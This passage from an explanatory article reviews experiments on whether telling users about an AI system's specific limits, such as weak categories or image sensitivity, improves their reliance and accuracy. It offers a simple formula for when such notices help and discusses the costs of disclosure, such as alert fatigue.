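| Hotel reviews | Under 50 words; more than three exclamation marks | Higher than without AI, but not clearly higher than with AI alone | No clear effect |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No clear difference between groups | No clear effect |
| Birds | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | Higher than without AI, but not clearly higher than with AI alone | Improvement over AI alone for woodpeckers, not wrens |

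The notice helped most clearly with the woodpeckers. People could tell the two species apart fairly well without AI, but did much worse when they saw the AI's mostly wrong answers without a notice. They were more accurate when the notice accompanied those answers, so it seems mainly to have prevented the harm that the AI's advice would otherwise have done.

On the satellite images, people got about 90% right without AI and could spot many of the AI's mistakes without help, so a notice could improve little.

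The failure on hotel reviews is more surprising. A review could only be genuine or fake, so if the system was right 20% of the time, the opposite answer was right 80% of the time. Reversing every AI answer in the two weak categories would have given people seven correct answers on those ten reviews instead of three. Either they did not draw this conclusion or they did not trust the figures enough to act on it. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants did not know what to do once they knew the AI was probably wrong. A notice might work better if it recommended an action.

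The researchers say the notices also made people rely more on the AI where no notice appeared, which helped because the AI was right on 95% of those items. The evidence for this is only suggestive. Compared with no AI, accuracy on ordinary hotel reviews was about 14 percentage points higher with AI alone and about 21 points higher with AI and notices, but the researchers report no significant difference between the two AI groups.

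The notices did not significantly change how much people said they trusted the AI or how helpful they found it. Zhou and colleagues' cards did change trust, but they did not make people surer of their decisions. A trust questionnaire could therefore miss the benefit of a specific notice and make a general warning look more useful than it is.

### A stated limit that raised trust

People don't always trust a system less when they learn about its limits. In an experiment by Ventura and colleagues, 418 UK adults used the skin-lesion classifier that shows a reliability score next to its melanoma score. Before judging 15 cases, participants read one of five introductions. One had no examples. Three others showed two example predictions: both confident, both unconfident, or one of each. The last also showed one of each and explained that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image can greatly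 change the prediction, although the lesion is the same.

People who read about this limit rated their trust in the predictions at 73 out of 100 on average, compared with 67 for those who saw no examples. The difference was just under 6 points after the researchers adjusted for participants' backgrounds. But people who saw the same kinds of examples without the limit averaged about 71, and the remaining 2 points could be due to chance, so the examples may account for much of the increase.

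Ventura and colleagues conclude that disclosing limits was the only thing that reliably affected calibration, which they define as the distance between people's ratings and measures of the classifier's performance. The groups with the most and the least information differed significantly on three of six calibration measures for trust and four of six for people's estimates of accuracy. These differences don't show that disclosing the limit made trust more appropriate, because average trust in all five groups was already statistically indistinguishable from the accuracy of the predictions people had seen. An average also can't show whether people trusted the right predictions more than the wrong ones.

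Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, but only the researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so participants had little to learn from. The paper also reports that the set of cases a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in calibration of trust, compared with 3% for the introduction, and interprets this as a sign that people noticed how good the predictions were. However, calibration was the distance between trust ratings and performance measures, and most of those measures differed between sets, so calibration would vary even if everyone gave the same ratings. The set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, and the introduction explained 5.4%.

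### When a stated limit improves decisions

These mixed results fit a fairly simple explanation. A stated limit helps when people can recognise the cases it applies to and have a better way to handle them. It also has to change what they do, which it won't if they would have noticed the problem anyway. As a rough formula, the gain in accuracy is

gain = w × d × (h − a)

Here w is the share of all cases that people recognise as covered by the limit, and d is the extra share of those cases in which the notice leads them to replace the AI's answer. The alternative's success rate is h and the AI's is a.

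With the woodpeckers, all of these were favourable. The notice appeared next to the relevant image, the AI was right only 20% of the time, people could do better themselves, and without the notice they often followed the AI. With the satellite images, d was probably close to zero because people were already correcting the mistakes. The skin-lesion limit was true but hard to use, since people couldn't tell from one image whether a slight rotation would change its score. As lay people, they also had no good way to diagnose the lesion themselves.

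The formula also shows why stating a specific limit can improve accuracy more than a general warning. Suppose 20% of an office's invoices are handwritten, the system gets 70% of those right, and a clerk who enters them by hand gets 98% right. If a notice about handwritten invoices leads clerks to enter an additional 70% of them by hand, overall accuracy rises by 0.2 × 0.7 × (0.98 − 0.70), or about 4 percentage points. If a general warning leads clerks to enter the same number of invoices chosen at random, on which the system averages 92%, accuracy rises by only 0.14 × (0.98 − 0.92), or about 0.8 points.

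When people's own answers are worse than the AI's, an accurate warning about the AI's limits lowers accuracy if it leads them to trust their own answers instead. In Cohen and colleagues' second experiment, people solved about 25% of the visual puzzles alone. Suppose the AI was right on 40% of some difficult kind of puzzle. People who were told this and responded by trusting their own answers would do worse. Poelitz and colleagues describe a similar result from Zhang and colleagues. People accepted more answers when the AI showed high confidence than when it showed low confidence, but their decisions did not improve, because the cases that were difficult for the AI were also difficult for them.

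The alternative to relying on the AI system can be the user's own judgement, an expert, the original document or a phone call to a supplier. A notice that names this alternative may help more than one that only gives a success rate, though none of these experiments compared the two.

People can more easily recognise cases where a system is less reliable if the system points them out. In Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle experiment, hedges marked individual mistakes, but only because the researchers already knew which puzzle placements were wrong. A real system can't identify its mistakes this way, but it can often detect what kind of case it is handling. An invoice-reading system could show its success rate for handwriting whenever it detects handwriting, so that clerks wouldn't have to remember the figure from a document they read months ago.

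This explanation was proposed after the results were known, and the experiments differed in many ways besides the type of notice. A direct test would keep the notice the same and vary whether people have a good alternative and whether they see the notice next to the relevant cases or only at the start.

### The costs of disclosure

Seeing a system's failures can make people distrust it more than they should. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) asked 234 people to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI system that was right 80% of the time. Before or between these tasks, some participants worked through eight examples designed to teach them the system's strengths and weaknesses. In these examples, they judged whether the system's advice was right, corrected its explanations and received feedback.

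The training reduced reliance without making it more appropriate. People who saw the system's weaknesses early also underestimated its accuracy. The advice was wrong in half of the training examples but only a fifth of the real tasks, so the examples made failures look more common than they were. In Cabrera and colleagues' version of the task, people without AI got about 56% right. Someone with that success rate would usually do worse by rejecting advice that is right 80% of the time. Examples of failures should therefore come with a figure for how common they are.

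People can begin to ignore warnings if they see them constantly. Cabrera and colleagues cite research on this effect, called alert fatigue, and recommend limiting notices to failures that are common or have serious consequences. Checks are then also more likely to find an error, as when a clerk checks only the handwritten invoices.

A list of limits can also make people too confident in whatever it leaves out. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people relied more on the AI where no notice appeared. If so, the extra reliance helped only because the researchers had put nearly all the AI's mistakes in the categories that carried notices. Developers of real systems rarely know all the weak spots. There is some evidence that other kinds of reassurance have a similar effect. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which certifying an AI system raised people's trust before they used it and made them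 less vigilant.

Suppose a scope statement mentions handwriting but not credit notes, and the system gets 40 of 100 credit notes wrong. If clerks then check only 10% of the documents that carry no warning, down from 30%, they will catch about 4 of those mistakes instead of 12. Listing credit notes as "not tested", as the office's own statement does, could keep clerks from assuming that the system handles them well because there is no warning. None of these experiments tested whether people treat "not tested" as a reason to check.
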